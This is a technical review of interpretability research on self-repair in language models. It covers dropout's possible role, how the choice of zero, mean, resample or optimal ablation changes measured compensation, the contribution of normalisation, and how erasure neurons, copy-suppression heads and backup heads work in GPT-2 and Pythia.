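Compensation occurs in the Chinchilla-family model and in Pythia, which were trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Dropout may still add to compensation that would exist anyway, and it may have produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues made only the second of these claims, since they studied GPT-2 small. Similar behaviour in two models can have different causes, but a single explanation for all the families is simpler, and that explanation can't be dropout. The finding therefore makes dropout a less likely explanation for GPT-2 small's behaviour, but doesn't rule it out.

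The published figures don't show whether dropout adds to self-repair. GPT-2 small, trained with dropout, lost only about 5% of its logit difference when researchers ablated its name mover heads, while the Chinchilla-family model recovered at most about 70% of the lost logit. But the two teams also removed different components by different kinds of ablation, used different tasks and measures, and studied models of very different sizes, and any one of these differences could explain the gap.

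Comparing model families also cannot distinguish between the other explanations, because natural dropout, the side-effect reading and the artifact reading all allow for compensation in models trained without dropout.

### Models that differ only in dropout

A cleaner comparison would use models that differ only in dropout. Liu and colleagues trained such models, though to test whether dropout still helps large language models rather than to study self-repair. Developers introduced dropout to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that generalise. Large language models now usually see each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it.

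The comparison used BERT, which fills in hidden words in a sentence, and Pythia, in versions with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models were trained with dropout rates between zero and 0.3 on the attention and MLP blocks. Some used "early dropout", which was switched off after the first 35% of training.

The models trained without dropout predicted held-out text more accurately. In pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, the Pythia versions without dropout more often gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The BERT version without dropout scored higher after further training on question answering, and slightly higher on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than none. A rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs per setting.

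These results help explain why large models are no longer trained with dropout. They also limit the dropout hypothesis, because even if dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, it could not explain self-repair in a current model trained without it.

Liu and colleagues did not ablate components or measure compensation. In their closest experiment, they edited facts in BERT models trained with and without dropout. They randomly reassigned the answers to factual statements, edited each model to give the new answers, and tested it on phrasings not used for the edit. With enough training, MEND, which converts the gradient for the new answer into a change in the weights, succeeded more often in the model without dropout. ReFT, which leaves the weights alone and learns a small adjustment to the internal vectors, worked about equally well in both.

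They suggest that dropout leads a model to store facts less locally, as "multiple independent copies", so that changing one copy leaves the others in place. If correct, this would be the best available evidence that dropout creates redundancy in a language model, but it is only a hypothesis about why one editing method, MEND, did worse, and they did not look for the copies. MEND relies on gradients, which dropout could have changed in some other way. They suggest that ReFT showed no difference because it confines its edits to separate directions, which is plausible, but they did not test this either.

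Independent copies would also provide redundancy without self-repair. In the toy calculation, two heads that always supply the same amount limit the damage from losing one, but self-repair is zero because neither changes its output. The editing result fits that arrangement at least as well as it fits a backup that activates when something is missing. It is therefore some evidence that dropout makes models more redundant, but almost none that it makes later components compensate.

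### Training with whole layers missing

Layer dropping, such as stochastic depth, is similar to dropout but removes whole layers rather than individual activations. Training with it exposes the model to many states like the one created by zero-ablating a whole layer.

A model trained with layer dropout would show what compensation looks like when a network has learned to work with missing layers. Researchers could check whether its later layers change their output when a layer is removed or carry on as before, and then see which pattern ordinary models resemble. If the two kinds of model compensated to the same extent and through the same sorts of component, layer dropout would seem to add little to what ordinary training already produces. The comparison would need an otherwise identical model trained with every layer present, because residual networks for image recognition tolerate the loss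 of layers even when trained without layer dropout.

Layer dropping has also been used in language models for other purposes. *No Train No Gain* (2023) examines it as a way to train BERT more efficiently and finds that it guards against overfitting when a model passes over the same text many times. The paper that introduced the method for BERT used 186 passes over its dataset, compared with 40 for the original BERT. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for ordinary dropout, whose benefits largely disappear when the model sees each text once. Both findings concern how well the intact model learns and don't show how later layers respond when one is missing.

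### A matched test of self-repair

Each study discussed here did half of the experiment needed to test the dropout hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in models trained with and without dropout, but they did not compare the two groups, which also differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues varied only dropout but did not measure self-repair. They have released their code and trained models, so another team could measure self-repair in those models.

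The team would take Pythia models trained at different dropout rates, switch dropout off, and resample-ablate one head at a time on text the models have not seen. For each head, they would fit a line relating the head's direct effect on each token to the self-repair after ablation. A slope is safer than an average percentage because Rushing and Nanda found that dividing self-repair by the direct effect gives extreme values where the direct effect is small. The team would also need to separate the response of later heads and MLP layers from that of the final normalisation, because a change in the typical size of the residual stream could otherwise look like a change in learned backup.

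Even matched models are hard to compare. Heads in separately trained models do not correspond, so head 9.6 in one model may do the same task as head 8.3 in another. The team would have to compare all the heads in each model together, or first find the name movers in each by testing which heads copy names. Models trained without dropout also predict better, and a better model might compensate differently for that reason alone. Comparing checkpoints with equal prediction error would help, although the models would then have trained for different lengths of time. Liu and colleagues also trained their larger Pythia model on batches of only four sequences, so it may have fewer specialised heads than the original. It would be worth checking that this model can do the IOI task before drawing conclusions from how it does it.

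The early-dropout models could also show whether backups have any use besides compensating for dropout. If they have none, nothing would maintain them once dropout stops, and they should fade over the remaining 65% of training. If they persist, they are probably useful in the intact model too. That would favour the view that training shapes components for ordinary text and they compensate incidentally, even if dropout helped to form them.

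Liu and colleagues applied dropout to the attention and MLP blocks together, so a new set of training runs should separate the two. Only dropout on attention weights regularly deletes a head's main signal. If self-repair is learned robustness to such deletions, dropout on attention weights should produce most of any increase in compensation among heads, and dropout on layer outputs should produce little. Another set of runs could vary dropout and tied embeddings independently to show which accounts for the stronger copy suppression in GPT-2. Each Pythia run took Liu and colleagues eight days on two GPUs, a moderate amount of compute by the standards of the field.

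If self-repair were equally strong at every dropout rate, that would largely rule out the dropout hypothesis, at least for models of this size. A rise with the dropout rate would show that dropout contributes, and the strength at a rate of zero would show how much compensation has some other source. A rise would still be ambiguous, because dropout might spread tasks across more heads, and heads that share a task may compensate for one another without having been trained to respond to a missing head. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to examine what the compensating heads do when no head is missing. Self-repair could also fall as the dropout rate rises, if dropout replaces heads that depend on one another with heads that work independently. Models trained with dropout would then show less self-repair even though removing a head harmed their performance less.

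## Comparisons of zero, mean and resample ablation

If self-repair is an artifact of the abnormal state that ablation creates, ablations that create a less abnormal state should produce less self-repair. Researchers can test this on any trained model by changing what they substitute for a component's output.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation in their survey of self-repair, so they measured how much compensation remains when a head's output is replaced with one it actually produces. They ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of the Pile and recorded every head's direct effect on the correct next token at each position. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the correct token's logit changed. They also used a million tokens each for the smaller Pythia models and for GPT-2 small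 and medium, and fewer for the other models.

Averaged over the whole sample, many Pythia-1B heads fell between no self-repair and perfect self-repair.

An average over all tokens can hide what a head does, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore also averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Many later-layer heads showed self-repair on these tokens in every model family tested, but the amount varied widely between heads.

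So compensation persists even when the replacement is a natural output. It was usually partial, leaving a small but noticeable drop in the logit. It was also as noisy with single heads as in McGrath and colleagues' earlier experiments, which resampled whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that single heads would give cleaner results.

Rushing and Nanda plotted four hand-picked Pythia-410M heads token by token. Two were self-repaired on average, despite the scatter. The other two, L23H1 (layer 23, head 1) and L20H14, showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. That is unsurprising for a head with little direct effect, but L20H14 often has a large one, and they suggest that self-repair may offset nearly all of it.

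The survey used only one kind of replacement, so we can't tell from it whether self-repair would have been greater under zero or mean ablation. Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were also self-repaired, which suggests that the final normalisation is one source of self-repair, because in Pythia nothing else can compensate for a last-layer head.

### How normalisation restores part of a logit

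Let r be the residual stream after the last layer, σ its normalisation scale, and w the unembedding direction of the correct token. Apart from constants, the token's logit is r·w/σ. Suppose an experimenter replaces the output h of a last-layer head with h′. No later component reads the change, so the stream becomes r + (h′ − h), its scale becomes σ′, and the new logit is

logit′ = (r·w + (h′ − h)·w) / σ′

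Direct effects use the original scale, so (h′ − h)·w equals σ × ΔDE, just as r·w equals σ × logit. Substituting both gives

logit′ = (σ/σ′) × (logit + ΔDE)

and subtracting the original logit gives the formula introduced earlier,

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × ΔDE

In the earlier example, the logit was 10, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and σ/σ′ was 1.02 (a stream about 2% smaller). The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The difference of 0.19 is the self-repair, although no component has responded. With σ frozen at its original value, the logit would fall by the full 0.50.

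The restored amount depends mostly on the token's logit and hardly at all on the head's contribution. If the head's direct effect on the same token were only 0.1, normalisation would add back almost 0.2 and the logit would rise by about 0.1. With these numbers, ablating any head with a direct effect below about 0.196 raises the logit. The overshoot here comes from division alone, though it might look like overcompensation by a backup.

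This kind of repair also helps the prediction less than the change in one logit suggests. The final normalisation multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it widens the gaps between logits without changing their order. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 logits by 0.2. The model becomes more confident in the token with the highest logit, even when a different token was ahead before the ablation.

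Normalisation is a poor explanation of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the logit gap between the two names shrank by only about 5%. If the name movers had supplied half of that gap, the final normalisation would have had to nearly double what remained. Gong and colleagues also found that freezing normalisation made the backup heads in this circuit easier to detect.

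The stream tends to shrink because components' outputs often point in similar directions. If u is the rest of the stream, the squared length of the whole is

‖u + h‖² = ‖u‖² + 2u·h + ‖h‖²

and the middle term is positive when the head agrees with the others. Suppose u has a length of 100, and h has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.4 with u. The full stream then has a length of about 102.1. Zeroing the head reduces this to 100, which gives the ratio of 1.02 used above.

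Replacing h with an equally long output from unrelated text, at right angles to u, gives a length of about 100.1, and the ratio is still close to 1.02. A natural replacement therefore makes almost no difference here, because the extra length came from the head's output aligning with those of the other components on this particular text.

### The three replacements on last-layer heads

To compare the three kinds of ablation, Rushing and Nanda ablated L11H2, a last-layer head in Pythia-160M that they chose because it shows the effect well. From a million tokens, they kept the 2% on which the head had the highest direct effect. The original scale was larger than the scale after ablation on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

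Geometry alone can explain this order, so the fact that the least natural replacement shrinks the stream most reliably doesn't clearly support the artifact view. Zeros add no length to the stream. The mean adds a little, because the parts of a head's output that vary from text to text partly cancel in the average. A resampled output has its full length and is occasionally long enough, or well enough aligned with the stream, to make up for what was removed, though the stream still shrank on nine tokens in ten.

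These percentages measure how often the stream shrank but not by how much, and the reduction can be considerable. In another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, zero ablation reduced the length of the stream by around 5%. If the logit is 10 and the direct effect is 0.5, a 5% reduction produces self-repair of 0.50, which cancels the loss exactly. For any smaller direct effect, the logit would rise.

Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M could increase the correct logit even on tokens where the head's direct effect was positive. (They label this head L11H10 in the text and L11H0 in the figure caption.) The head was helping the prediction on those tokens, and nothing had replaced it, but a researcher who used only zero ablation could conclude that the head was harming the prediction or that the model had more than made up for its loss.

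Other heads were less sensitive to the choice of ablation method. In GPT-2 small, zero ablating L11H3 had an extreme effect on the scale, but all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts for another head in the same layer. (This head is labelled L11H11 in the text and L11H10 in the caption.) GPT-2's last MLP layer runs after these heads, so the final scale also reflects any response from that layer. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to freeze normalisation while ablating.

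### What the 30% estimate measures

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. For each token, they took the self-repair that later heads and MLP layers did not account for and divided it by the head's direct effect.

This fraction can become extreme when the direct effect is small. With the logit still at 10 and the ratio at 1.02, a direct effect of 1 gives a share of 18%, one of 0.5 gives 38%, and one of 0.01 gives about 2,000%. Rushing and Nanda found the averages over all tokens too extreme to interpret, so they kept only the top 2% of tokens by direct effect and clipped each share to between 0% and 100%.

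Filtering and clipping both affect the result. Filtering excludes tokens with tiny denominators, but it also selects tokens on which the head probably agrees most with the rest of the stream. Clipping raises negative shares and lowers very large ones. If three tokens had shares of −50%, 20% and 300%, their average would be 90% before clipping and 40% after.

An average of 30% could mean that normalisation offsets about 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it offsets the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none on the others. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge something close to the second reading, because on many tokens the normalisation term is larger than the direct effect. Heads in the same layer also differ greatly, which the average does not show.

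Their discussion later restates the figure as up to around 30% of the self-repair, rather than of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair is 0.3, a normalisation term of 0.15 is 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. So later heads and MLP layers are not necessarily responsible for the remaining 70% of self-repair, and for last-layer heads in Pythia they are responsible for none of it.

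The estimate may also miss some effects of normalisation. Each layer in these models normalises the stream before reading from it. If an ablation shrinks the stream halfway through the network, later normalisations slightly enlarge every other component's signal, and the layers that read it may respond more strongly. The breakdown counts this as a change in the heads or MLP layers, because only the final normalisation has its own term.

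Normalisation may matter much less in other settings. Ahmad and colleagues, using different models and a different measure, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to normalisation. The 30% figure is good evidence that the effect is not negligible, which is all Rushing and Nanda claim, but it can't be used as a correction factor in other experiments.

### Why researchers resample

Rushing and Nanda, and McGrath and colleagues, took resample ablation from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that Chan and colleagues published in 2022 for testing explanations of a network's behaviour. An explanation implies that certain connections do not matter. The experimenter replaces the activations that pass along those connections with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should survive. Redwood Research contrasts this with adding random noise,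 which takes the model off-distribution and may have no effect when the activations are much larger than the noise.

Zero and mean ablation can bias a measurement of a component's usefulness in either direction. For example, in a network that predicts a number, a component may be irrelevant to the inputs under study but have an average output that raises the prediction. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful when the prediction was already too high, because the error grows, and harmful when it was too low, because the error shrinks.

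Suppose dropout has trained a network to use component A normally and to switch to component B whenever A outputs zero. Zero ablation switches B on, and this self-repair keeps the prediction almost unchanged, so A seems unimportant. Under resample ablation, A's output is still nonzero, so B stays off and the prediction gets worse.

Weaker compensation under resampling than under zero ablation would therefore be consistent with both an artifact and a learned backup that activates only when another head has no output. But such backups can't account for all the self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's survey, because the ablated heads still had outputs. If these models have such backups, the survey would largely have missed them.

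### What resampling leaves abnormal

Resampling keeps the head's own output natural, but the combination with the rest of the stream can still be abnormal. When L11H2 was resampled, the stream shrank more often than it grew. The two should have been about equally common if the resampled outputs fitted the rest of the stream as well as the originals did, so these combinations differ from ordinary ones in at least one systematic way. Part of the imbalance comes from selecting tokens on which the head had a strong direct effect. A slightly shorter stream is not very strange in itself. A conflict of content, such as two different names in the stream where there should be one, could affect later heads more, but it would barely change the normalisation scale.

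Experimenters can reduce the conflict by taking the replacement from an input that resembles the original, a method Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. The two inputs usually share all but a few tokens, which helps keep the inserted information consistent with the rest of the network. Li and Janson regard this as the main reason for the method's popularity. However, someone has to design suitable pairs of inputs for every task, and a replacement that depends on the original input can leak useful information about it.

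Wang and colleagues' template averages were also consistent with the grammar and word order represented in the rest of the network. McGrath and colleagues took their replacements from the same collection of factual prompts, and Rushing and Nanda took theirs from unrelated text. Recovery was most complete in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the replacements best fitted the rest of the network. The artifact view predicts the opposite, although the studies also differ in task, model and measure.

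Gong and colleagues ablated the same three name movers in GPT-2 small, on the same task as Wang and colleagues, but did so by zeroing the heads' contributions. The gap between the two names fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%, compared with about 5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Most of the gap survived in both cases, so the recovery does not depend on a particular replacement, and it was no more complete under zero ablation. This doesn't rule out extra compensation under zero ablation, because zeroing may also do extra damage that hides it, and the two teams used different sentences.

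*Results from the interpretability hackathon* lists the project that comes closest to a direct test. It found that the backup name movers have backups of their own, and that all of these heads are robust to the choice of replacement distribution. This agrees with the comparison above, but it is a one-line report of a hackathon project and deserves little weight on its own.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson look for the replacement that does the least damage, rather than a natural one. Their optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the same constant a* on every input, chosen to minimise the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. They start from the component's mean output and adjust a* by gradient descent.

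Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert values that do not depend on the current input. Resample ablation in effect draws a constant at random, so its average damage is an average over many constants and cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. The damage from the optimal constant is therefore the minimum for all methods of this kind. Every method deletes the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage above this minimum to spoofing, meaning misleading information that the replacement inserts.

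They measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. For each ablation method, the table gives the damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under that method, for the median component. It also gives the correlation between the method's ranking of components and the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
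|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, resample ablation nearly six times and mean ablation three times. Resample ablation did more harm than mean ablation even though it uses outputs the component really produces, while the average may be one it never produces. This makes sense if conflicting information is the main problem, because an output from another sentence carries specific, wrong information and an average is vaguer.

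This affects measured self-repair because the formula gives a net figure. If a later head adds 0.3 to the correct logit after an ablation, but conflicting information subtracts 0.2, the measured self-repair is only 0.1. A better-fitting replacement would remove the conflict and could leave the 0.3 intact, which would raise measured self-repair. Partial and noisy self-repair under resampling may therefore be stronger compensation partly offset by damage. On the artifact view, self-repair should fall as the internal state becomes more natural, but the net figure could rise even if part of the compensation were an artifact.

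Li and Janson compared whole predictions before and after ablation. They did not measure self-repair, because they did not separate the component's direct effect from the response of later components. A small loss under optimal ablation could mean that the component mattered little, or that later components compensated for its removal.

Optimal ablation may favour compensation. Gradient descent optimizes the constant for its effect on the final prediction, after every later component has responded. For a name mover, a good constant might be one that promotes no name and so lets the backup heads copy the right one. This fits Li and Janson's aim of finding the best performance the model could achieve without the component. It also means that their measure of importance already subtracts self-repair.

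A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the component's output with the optimal constant and measuring the changes in the logit and in the component's direct effect. If self-repair disappeared, the case for an artifact would be much stronger. If it stayed the same or grew, conflicting information would be an unlikely cause. The researcher would need to freeze normalisation in either case, because a constant that does little damage can still reduce the norm of the residual stream.

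Other teams have since adopted optimal ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it among the replacements used to search for circuits. It trains one constant for each component in advance, for up to 1,000 steps, to minimise the prediction error on the task itself. Such constants would be a convenient starting point for measuring self-repair.

### How the replacement changes circuit results

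Most other comparisons of replacement values come from research on circuits, the small sets of components that researchers believe are responsible for a behaviour. These studies usually ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. They do not measure self-repair, and their design limits it because the components outside the circuit are ablated and cannot compensate. But they show how much a conclusion can depend on the replacement values.

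Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for circuits that reproduce its behaviour on IOI sentences. With circuits of 1,000 connections, the remaining error under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The ablation method also changed how good the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand looked. It looked nearly as good as possible under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with about 85% less error, which made the hand-built circuit look quite poor.

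Causal scrubbing also gave a mixed result for this circuit. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes a test in which only the circuit's attention heads and all the MLP layers kept their proper inputs. On average, 50% of the original logit difference remained, but the standard deviation was 57 percentage points, so on many sentences the model's preference for the right name was almost gone or had reversed.

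Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resample ablation of individual neurons with their own method, peak ablation, in language models and vision transformers. The best method depended on the model and the conditions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes a related difficulty: "the ablation determines the task". For example, zero ablation removes the grammatical information that a mean over IOI sentences would keep, so the two experiments test different things about the same heads.

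*Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a small experiment in which the two methods had opposite effects. The author used a sparse autoencoder, which splits the residual stream into many features, to find a feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words. On 2,000 test sequences, zero-ablating head 3 of that layer reduced the feature's activity by 57%. Mean-ablating the same head increased it by 7%, and no other head in the layer reduced it under mean ablation either. The author had already drafted an account of head 3 as the feature's source before trying mean ablation. The basic result held across three training runs of the autoencoder, but it concerns one feature in one layer, and the author did not try resample ablation.

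The author notes that the mean-ablation result could reflect many heads that each contribute a little, or backup heads, any one of which is enough. Backup in the sense of self-repair is unlikely here, at least among the heads of layer 12. These heads run in parallel, so they can't compensate for one another's ablation, and only that layer's MLP lies between them and the point where the author measured the feature. The disagreement between zero and mean ablation must therefore arise before most of the network can compensate.

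## What the compensating components do in the intact model

Researchers can also study the compensating components in the intact model, without the abnormal activations that ablation can cause. If a component has a useful function on ordinary text, it may compensate for a missing earlier component just by continuing to perform that function, which would make repair a side effect. This explanation is best supported for heads and neurons that normally oppose earlier components, and less well supported for backup heads.

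### Two ways to hide a loss

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate two ways in which a network can hide the loss of a component. An early component passes an input u on unchanged, so its output x equals u. A later component f can read both x and u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

An experimenter ablates the early component by setting x to 0. One function that keeps y the same is

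f = −x

which is erasure. The later component cancels the earlier one completely, so y is 0 both before and after the ablation. Another is

f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

which they call self-repair, in a narrower sense than Rushing and Nanda use. The later component does nothing while the early one works and supplies u when it fails, so y is u throughout.

With u = 1, the early component has a direct effect of 1 and ablating it doesn't change the output, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 1 for both functions. But in the intact model, the eraser contributes −1 and the backup contributes 0. The eraser's task is also simpler because it only has to read x, while the backup needs a separate route to u and has to compare the two.

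A component that is inactive in the intact model may be doing ordinary error correction rather than acting as a switch. Like the switch, the function f = u − x is 0 when x = u and u when x = 0, but its output is proportional to the shortfall in x. It copies u and subtracts whatever the early component has already supplied, and in the intact model the two terms cancel because there is no error to correct. If the experimenter halved x instead of removing it, this function would supply the missing half and keep y at u, while the switch would supply all of u and raise y to 1.5u.

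### Erasure neurons

Erasure in real models is usually partial. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x and a later one responds with −0.7x, so the early component raises the final logit by only 0.3x. One could even say that ablation gives the right answer here and the direct effect is misleading.

An ablation removes the cancellation only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component drove both, ablating the earlier one would leave the later component's −0.7x in place, and the logit would fall by the full x. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the term "erasure" only when there is a causal link between the two.

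McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda started with L10H11 in Pythia-160M, an attention head just before the final MLP layer. They resample-ablated the head and kept the 2% of tokens on which the final MLP layer compensated most. On each of these tokens, they picked the neuron that compensated most. That neuron typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards, although the layer as a whole almost always raised the correct token's logit.

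This way of choosing neurons partly guarantees the result. Even if the ablation merely scrambled the neurons' outputs, the neurons with the largest increases would tend to be ones that had started low, so they would look like erasers. Checking whether the neurons with the largest decreases show the opposite pattern would help test for this. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by adding up the responses of all later layers without selecting the ones that compensated.

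In a second experiment, Rushing and Nanda selected tokens by the head's direct effect instead, and ablated one late head in each of four models. A few neurons in the final MLP layer did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. They also report anecdotally that the repair from a few top neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's net repair.

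The net figure hides many changes that partly cancelled. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly changed, and that the other 40% changed by small amounts that were considerable in total. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for about half of all the change, counting increases and decreases alike. The top repairing neurons were mostly erasers in GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models. In Llama-7B, only the top one was an eraser on average, so most of its top repairing neurons were not repairing by opposing the token less.

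Rushing and Nanda also checked whether the same neurons compensate each time. For each of the 2% of tokens on which L10H11 was repaired most, they listed the ten neurons that contributed most. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of these lists, which rules out a single fixed set of repair neurons for this head. But if the lists were random, each of the 3,072 neurons would appear on about 0.3% of them, so the most frequent neuron appeared roughly 50 times as often as expected by chance.

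A plausible explanation is that each neuron counteracts particular kinds of prediction and does so less when an ablation removes one of them. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link with suppression neurons, which other researchers had found lower the probability of groups of related tokens. McGrath and colleagues point out that an erasing neuron may be hard to describe in terms of the text, because it responds to what the model has computed so far.

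### How a copy-suppression head works

The best-understood example of ordinary opposition is head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had labelled 10.7 and classed as a negative name mover. *Copy Suppression* describes what the head does on ordinary text. Given the words "All's fair in love and", it works in three steps.

1. Earlier components predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared. This adds the direction for "love" to the residual stream.
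2. L10H7 reads the stream, detects the prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The researchers tested the second and third steps on the weights alone. They gave the head a query that contained only the direction of one predicted token and compared the head's attention to every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, the head attended most to the predicted token. They then calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a given token. For 84.70% of tokens, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

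The head behaves similarly on real text. The team sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, earlier components had predicted a token copied from the context, and the head attended to that token and lowered its logit.

Removing the earlier prediction disables the second step, because without the direction for "love" in the residual stream, the head does not attend to "love" or lower its logit. On IOI sentences, the prediction comes from the name movers, which write the direction for "Mary". When the team replaced what L10H7 received from the name movers with the corresponding signal from a three-name sentence, the head attended almost equally to the two names. The difference between its attention weights on the right and wrong names averaged 0.08, and for L11H10, the other negative name mover, it was 0.0006.

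This kind of release can raise a head's contribution only to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 began to favour the correct name after they ablated the name movers. A head can do this while still suppressing the names it attends to. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, so if the head now attends slightly more to "John" and lowers John's logit, the difference increases.

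### How much copy suppression explains

*Copy Suppression* attributes 76.9% of L10H7's effect to this mechanism. The figure comes from an ablation that removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The head could respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and it could write only by lowering the logit of the token it attended to. This restriction changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as mean-ablating the head's direct effect did, which leaves 76.9%.

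Restrictions of the same kind also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a high score is less distinctive than it sounds. The figure also depends on the test. Measuring the absolute change in prediction error instead gave 45%. A stricter version, which recalculated the head's attention using only the direction of the predicted token, preserved 25%, or 61% when it also allowed for related words and used fitted adjustments for each token. Copy suppression is still clearly the head's main function, but other information in the residual stream helps determine when the head acts.

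The paper's 39% figure for self-repair is a separate quantity. The team ablated the name movers on IOI sentences and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. A head's share of self-repair was its change divided by the sum of all the changes. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%, so most of the compensation among heads on this task must come from other heads.

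Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a similar share in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family. They zero-ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name on IOI sentences, excluding copy-suppression heads. The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41 before the ablation and by only 0.09 afterwards, a release of 0.32. The remaining heads and MLP layers added 0.51, and total repair, including the final normalisation, was 0.97. Release was about a third of total repair, or 39% with normalisation left out. The exact match with the figure in *Copy Suppression* is probably a coincidence, since the two studies count different components.

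If release only removes existing opposition, a model with less opposition should show less release. Gupta and colleagues found this in the Pythia models. The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 (25% of its final value) in Pythia-410M, but by only 0.2 (5%) in Pythia-12B. For ablations that removed a direct contribution of 0.5, release offset about 73% of the loss in Pythia-410M and little more than 10% in Pythia-12B.

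However, they counted only two copy-suppression heads in each Pythia model. If the larger models spread suppression over more heads, the count would miss some of it, and any release of that suppression would be classified as backup. Their logit lens results help to answer this objection. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to show what the model would predict at that point. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest, it peaked at the last layer, which suggests that these models do less late suppression in total, whichever heads are responsible.

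Heads that suppress predictions can also compensate for each other. L10H7 lowers a predicted token's logit, which leaves less of the prediction for L11H10 to detect in the next layer. *Copy Suppression* reports that L11H10 suppressed more when L10H7's signal was removed, and that the path through L11H10 accounted for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on prediction error. Here too, L11H10 performs its usual function, suppressing a prediction that is still in the residual stream.

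### Backup heads

When the name movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit. Backup heads raise the logit of names they attend to, but they attend less to a name the name movers have predicted. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads subtract less from that name's logit and the backup heads add more to it.

*Copy Suppression* found this contrast in the weights. For 141 names, it calculated how a name mover's output would affect each later head's attention if the output passed directly to that head. The copied name ranked near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads. Because the calculation involves no ablation, it shows that the connection that inhibits the backup heads exists in the intact network. This is some of the better evidence against the artifact view.

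It is less clear what the backup heads detect. Most of them hardly changed when the researchers removed only the direction for "Mary" from the name movers' signal, so some other part of that signal must affect them. The researchers do not know what that part represents. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected backup heads but left it in place for every other component. The backup heads then contributed about the same or slightly less, whereas they had contributed more after a full ablation. At least in that experiment, they seem to have responded to changes in other components rather than directly to the missing signal.

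Two of Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have changed their output when the name movers were ablated. They run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0, so their inputs don't depend on the ablated heads. Wang and colleagues selected backup heads by their influence after the knockout, measured with later MLP layers and normalisations free to vary. Either head could have qualified through its existing contribution or through a change in how later layers processed it. Only the other six, in layers 10 and 11, can be backups in the sense of responding to the ablation.

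Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6, one of the compensating heads, already gives the right name an attention weight of 0.29 in the intact model, about half the average Wang and colleagues reported for the name movers. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is small, at 0.07, and removing the name movers triples it to 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads moving names on ordinary text without any ablation. The side-effect reading depends on such behavior, because it would explain why gradient descent preserves the skill. But they report only that such instances exist, not how common they are, which heads are involved, or whether the name movers are inactive at the time.

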